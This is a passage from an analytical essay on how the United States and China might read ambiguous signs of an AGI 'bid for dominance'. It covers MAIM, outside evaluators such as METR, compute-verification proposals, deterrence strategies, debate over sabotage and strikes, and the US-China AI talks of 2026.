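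Hendrycks and Khoja's defence of MAIM comes close to building this mistake into policy. They imagine a state that strengthens its AI projects against sabotage and ignores demands for transparency and talks, even after rivals have begun to escalate. They say rivals would then have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". A state that refused every offer would look more suspicious than one that only improved its security. But a peaceful government might also refuse to open its laboratories to a country that had just sabotaged one of them, so refusal would be much weaker evidence of belligerence than they suggest.

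Mazarr's alternative has a related problem. He warns that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", and proposes that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI. He also advises the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure while learning as much as possible about China's. Hidden infrastructure would be more likely to survive an attack, which should make both sides calmer. But an analyst in Beijing would see the United States hiding its most important AI work while increasing its spying on China's.

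The loop can also make an attack seem urgent. Arnold describes a government that reasons: they think we are close to superintelligence, so they will attack, so we must attack first. This can happen even if neither government is making a bid.

Openness would help break the loop, but the details that would best show a rival how fast a laboratory is moving may also help the rival catch up. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

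### Is ambiguity or speed the greater danger?

Two chapters in the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether slower AI progress would be safer. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives. States that can't tell what a rival has or wants tend to assume the worst and arm themselves, which alarms the rival. She points to 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, faster progress would shorten the dangerous period, provided governments could follow it through published tests, compute use and similar evidence. AGI might then help them predict how a rival would interpret a threat or a blockade.

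Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the danger. Competing companies cut corners, and he notes that outside testing of new models now often lasts days or weeks, though some companies used to hold models back for months. Governments would face the same pressure. Nuclear deterrence became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and military talks, but AI could change the strategic situation in weeks. A state that thought its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless might feel it had to strike first, even with incomplete information. Automated systems on both sides could also escalate a conflict before any human understood it.

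Suppose ambiguity creates a 3% chance each year of a false alarm that leads to an attack. Over 20 years the total risk is 1 − 0.97^20, or about 46%, compared with about 9% over three years. This supports Kreps if the yearly risk stays the same, but Brundage argues that it wouldn't. For three fast years to be as dangerous as 20 slow ones, the yearly risk would have to rise to about 18%, or six times as much. That increase is large, but not absurd if analysts have weeks instead of years to judge the evidence.

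Kreps's case also depends on two assumptions that look weaker at the end of 2026 than when she wrote. She expected full AGI to take another 15 to 30 years, so speeding it up would have removed many years of uncertainty. If the fast forecasts are even roughly right, few of those years remain. She also assumed that rivals would be able to watch the progress. Anthropic did give METR access, but American laboratories have been keeping their strongest models to themselves, so Beijing has had to judge faster progress with less evidence. On warning, at least, Brundage is probably closer to the truth, because slower progress would give analysts more time to check alarming reports even if secrecy stayed the same.

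## How can a rival resolve an ambiguous warning without force?

A government that has an alarming report about another government, and some time to check it, can ask that government for an explanation. The other government may lie, but even a lie is useful if it contains claims that someone can check later. The first government can also propose a limited inspection or ask for notice before any large change.

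### Questions worth asking

Suppose Washington notices that a Chinese laboratory has stopped selling its best model. It would do better to ask Beijing which test the model failed and what it must pass before release than to ask whether Beijing is making a bid for dominance, which any government would deny. A laboratory with a real safety problem should already have the answers, whereas one hiding a bid for dominance would have to invent them and then act consistently with them for months. Beijing could ask Washington the same questions about the models that Anthropic and OpenAI are holding back.

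Before asking a question, analysts should write down how each possible answer would change their estimate. If every answer would leave them just as suspicious, the question cannot help them resolve the warning. The KGB officers who treated museum repairs as a pretext would have failed this test.

How much a state's answer reveals also depends on how intrusive the requested check is. In an earlier example, a deep cut in computing power for customers raised the chance of a bid from 5% to 14%. Suppose the watching government then asks for a check, and that a state's willingness to accept it is unrelated to the cut itself. The table uses the invented refusal rates from the discussion of stronger signs. In that example, 70% of bidders and 10% of other states refuse a small check, while 95% and 80% refuse an intrusive one.

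| Request | Chance of a bid if the state accepts | Chance of a bid if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that one building still serves customers | 5% | 53% |
| Inspect the laboratory's research | 4% | 16% |

If the state agrees to the small check, its agreement cancels the original warning, even before anyone visits the building. The intrusive inspection would reassure the analyst slightly more, but most innocent states would refuse it.

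A government can roughly estimate how often innocent states would refuse a check by asking its own laboratories whether they would accept the same one from foreigners. If OpenAI's lawyers would reject it, then a refusing DeepSeek probably fears spying or copying. That fear is a weaker excuse if the government offers the same check in return, limits it to a yes-or-no answer and lets the other side help choose the inspectors.

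Asking about one building reveals that somebody has been watching it, and a bidder might respond by moving the work elsewhere. The watching government could include the question in a routine list of a dozen others, and should probably collect what evidence it can before sending the list.

Requests for notice are less accusing because they apply to everyone in advance. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. But notice helps only if it reaches the people watching for danger. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. Norway had notified Moscow weeks earlier, but nobody had told the operators.

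### Making a harmless explanation checkable

The watched state can also volunteer evidence. Before isolating a laboratory's network or merging two laboratories, it could tell its rival the reason and what would end the arrangement. Analysts could then check whether the change fits the stated reason. A state bidding for dominance could send such notices too, so they would prove little at first. But once both countries routinely sent them, a large change without one would be a good reason to investigate.

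Notice of a security change could also help thieves, who would know how long they had before it took effect. A state might therefore announce only the type of change, a few days ahead. It could give much longer notice of a state takeover, since knowing about a change of ownership doesn't help a hacker get in.

A laboratory that withholds a model can publish a condition for releasing it, as Anthropic did in November. To prove later that it had not invented its reasons after the fact, it could also write a full safety report, keep it secret and publish a short digital fingerprint computed from the text. If it released the report a year later, anyone could recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the text had not changed since the fingerprint was published, though not that the report was true.

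Governments could also make military AI easier to recognise. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on distinct hardware or safety protocols for military systems. They think companies would join so that they could charge governments higher prices and keep access to valuable markets. If the scheme worked, civilian laboratories could more easily show that they were civilian. A state with a secret project could ignore the standards, so the absence of the agreed military hardware would not prove that a laboratory was harmless.

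### Could Beijing trust an evaluator in San Francisco?

Outside evaluators already work inside two American laboratories. In October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to employees', and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

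These arrangements are valuable, but they were not designed to answer Beijing's question. METR could measure Anthropic's progress and its models' dangers perfectly without learning what the US government planned to do with the results. The comparison with bank examiners also makes these arrangements look stronger than they are, since examiners work for the state and a bank can't remove them.

METR showed some independence by reporting an unwelcome finding about Anthropic's warning threshold, but an official in Beijing would still see an American organisation reporting on an American company, with the most informative evidence removed from the report. If the US government classified part of the work, the evaluators might not be allowed to mention it.

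Foreign analysts may learn more from the continued presence of outside evaluators such as METR than from their reports. A government that secretly took over a laboratory would probably want outsiders without security clearances to leave, or at least stop publishing. If METR lost its access without a convincing explanation, Beijing should take notice. While METR stays and publishes freely, that is mild evidence against a takeover, although the government could leave the evaluators in place and do its secret work in another building.

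A foreign government could rely on evaluators only if it had some say in choosing them and they answered a question it cared about. Each government could pick from a list of specialists from other countries, who would report only whether a laboratory's compute use matched its declared purpose. The US government would need the same access to laboratories in Hangzhou. This arrangement would be hard to negotiate, but much less intrusive than letting Chinese officials read Anthropic's research.

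### Inspecting the chips

One of the most detailed plans for inspecting compute comes from MIRI, which also criticised MAIM for lacking a clear red line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely. Scher and colleagues fear that it would otherwise cause human extinction, so they want to halt dangerous development rather than just set up a warning system. Each government would need to be sure that the other had stopped, so much of the plan is about verification.

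The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek's R1 used roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, so the agreement would ban a new run of that size. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000.

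The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. If an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second and a training run achieves half of that, 16 of them would need two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and about four years to reach 10^24. The 250,000 chips that the imaginary laboratory moved to internal use would reach 10^24 in just over two hours, so an inspector who visited once a month could easily miss the whole run.

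Scher and colleagues want continuous monitoring. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers, spying and short-notice inspections. They would then track new chips from the few factories that make them. At first, inspectors would have constant physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms built into the chips might do some of the monitoring, but these still need to be developed.

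An agreement like this would also make some warning signs stronger evidence of a bid. Suppose that nobody has to register data centres, and that 40% of states bidding for dominance have a large unregistered one, as do 30% of other states. If a rival initially puts the chance of a bid at 5%, finding such a centre raises it to less than 7%. If a registration rule cut the share among other states to 2% but left the share among bidders at 40%, the same discovery would raise the chance from 5% to about 51%.

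Scher and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the agreement. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and better algorithms keep making models of any given size more capable, so the agreement would also have to restrict some AI research, which is much harder to monitor than a building full of chips. Inspections could leak sensitive information, and the United States would give up its lead. The agreement might also stop working if AI methods changed or chips became more widespread. There isn't yet the political will to adopt it.

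Monitoring would begin by distinguishing chips that train new models from chips that run existing ones. A chip running an AI agent that does AI research would fall in the same group as one running a bank's customer-service chatbot, so an inspector who could make only this distinction would miss some of the internal deployment that matters most for detecting a dominance bid. To catch it, the inspector would need to know what the agents were working on, which is what laboratories least want to reveal.

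### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

A state that fears an attack on its AI projects may not want to wait for such an agreement. Karl Mueller describes three strategies for averting attacks in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, and two of them can easily look like preparations for a bid.

Under "protect and preempt", a state makes an attack unlikely to succeed, for example by defending, hiding or strengthening its data centres, or by keeping spare capacity elsewhere. Much of this is expensive and may slow the state's own AI work, and an attacker can still attack whatever the state left unprotected. Mueller notes that the same logic can extend to striking the rival's means of attack first. Even without such a strike, a foreign analyst would see hidden buildings, guarded networks and duplicate supplies of chips, all of which would also fit a bid for dominance.

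"Threaten and respond" relies on retaliation. Mueller thinks the punishment would have to be worse than similar damage to the attacker's own AI projects, because a state that was losing the race might gladly sacrifice its projects to destroy the leader's. The threat would also have to be believable. A clear red line makes it more believable, but also shows the rival how far it can safely go. Retaliation is hard to threaten if the attacker expects to stay unidentified. A state following this strategy would develop weapons that could reach deep into its rival's territory and networks, and the rival could not be sure they were only for retaliation.

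A state can "reassure and reward" its rivals, making it more attractive for them to leave its projects alone than to attack them. It might share technology, accept inspections or even leave its own data centres vulnerable. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state driven into a disastrous war by desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI might feel similarly. He warns that reputations change slowly, so suspicious foreigners will always find something that confirms their fears. States can also break their promises, and rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well.

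A state cannot fully pursue all three strategies at once. Protecting itself as well as possible removes the vulnerability that would reassure a rival, and the openness that calms a rival may help it choose targets. A rival can also badly misread signals. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a private crisis simulation with American and Chinese teams in which the Americans believed their moves showed restraint, but the Chinese took them for preparations to fight.

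Some measures avoid most of this conflict. Spare capacity and a better ability to identify who carried out a cyberattack both make an attack less useful without threatening anyone. Mueller also advises a leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. Trump did not try to sound modest in the foreword to his AI plan, and Mueller admits that companies looking for investors will drown out any government that does try.

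### The case for planning to intervene

A CNAS report by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official, recommended an exercise on when and how to stop China from developing AGI. The report considers several stages, including one in which a single country is on the verge of AGI and one in which it already has it. A government that had never considered when and how to act might improvise badly in a crisis. An exercise could also show officials how little they would know when they had to decide.

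Stokes also suggested that a country that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's AGI through infiltration or cyberattack. He thought cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Wilkins (2026) quotes the suggestion in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* and credits the South China Morning Post with the story. Bombing is another option, but *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, an article on a French technology site, quotes Stokes as calling it the most dangerous and the most likely to lead to war. The headlines made his proposal sound more aggressive than an exercise.

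Before attacking, a government would need to know that there was a bid, which site to hit and whether the laboratory had copied its model's weights elsewhere. Suppose analysts think there is a 50% chance of a bid. If there is one, they are 70% sure they have found the right site, and if so, 50% sure that it holds the only usable copy. An attack would then have about an 18% chance of stopping a bid and a 50% chance of hitting a country that wasn't making one. Even a successful attack might only delay the project, because the researchers would still know how to build the model.

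Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, but Mueller points out that attacks small enough to hide may do less damage. The victim might also eventually discover who was responsible, and would then have much better evidence of hostile intentions than activity at a data centre provides. Mueller adds that preventive war, which a state starts because fighting now seems better than fighting later, is usually illegal.

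Planning has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Once Beijing has read that Washington should rehearse an intervention, it has a good reason to hide its data centres, which American analysts might then report as a warning sign. Washington could still reasonably hold a private exercise, since governments plan for many wars they hope to avoid. But the exercise should let the players ask Beijing questions, and they should not know at the start whether Beijing is making a bid for dominance.

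### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official talks on AI between the United States and China have been rare. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, dates the last official dialogue before this year's agreement to May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser at the time, calls this their first substantive joint statement on AI's dangers to national security in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*.

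Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Hass and Chan report in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* that American Treasury officials had said beforehand that they wanted to discuss security and threats from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Zhu (2026) reports in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* that China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement and spoke of promoting AI's development as well as governing it. Neither side described the talks as a way to ask about suspicious projects.

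*Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that American officials had hoped for at least one round of talks on AI before Xi visited Washington in late September. They wanted a working group of technical experts with the authority to negotiate. After many delays, the American and Chinese governments instead added AI to a meeting about trade and other issues.

During the visit, the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). It also promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which makes it harder to use software to search official documents for signs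 of a race to superintelligence.

The American and Chinese accounts of the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ. Trump announced his "joint guardrails" the next day. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

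China's official English account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither agreement. According to it, Xi said the countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The only new agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Xinhua's longer Chinese account adds that Trump suggested cooperation on farm products, energy and superintelligence. Neither account mentions the dialogue due to meet by November.

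The American statements could still be accurate, because leaders often agree in conversation on things that only one side publicises. But Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the rule on military decisions would work. Analysts can't use a breach of the rule as a warning sign until they know what would count as a breach.

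The incident channel is more promising. A sudden lockdown often follows an accident or a theft, so a government could use the channel to ask whether one had happened, without accusing anyone of a bid for dominance. The two governments could later use it to give notice of state takeovers and other large changes at laboratories. Before the September visit, Sam Altman told Fortune that a deal on AI would be "like a one-page document". A promise to give notice could be that short, but both governments would have to publish the same text.
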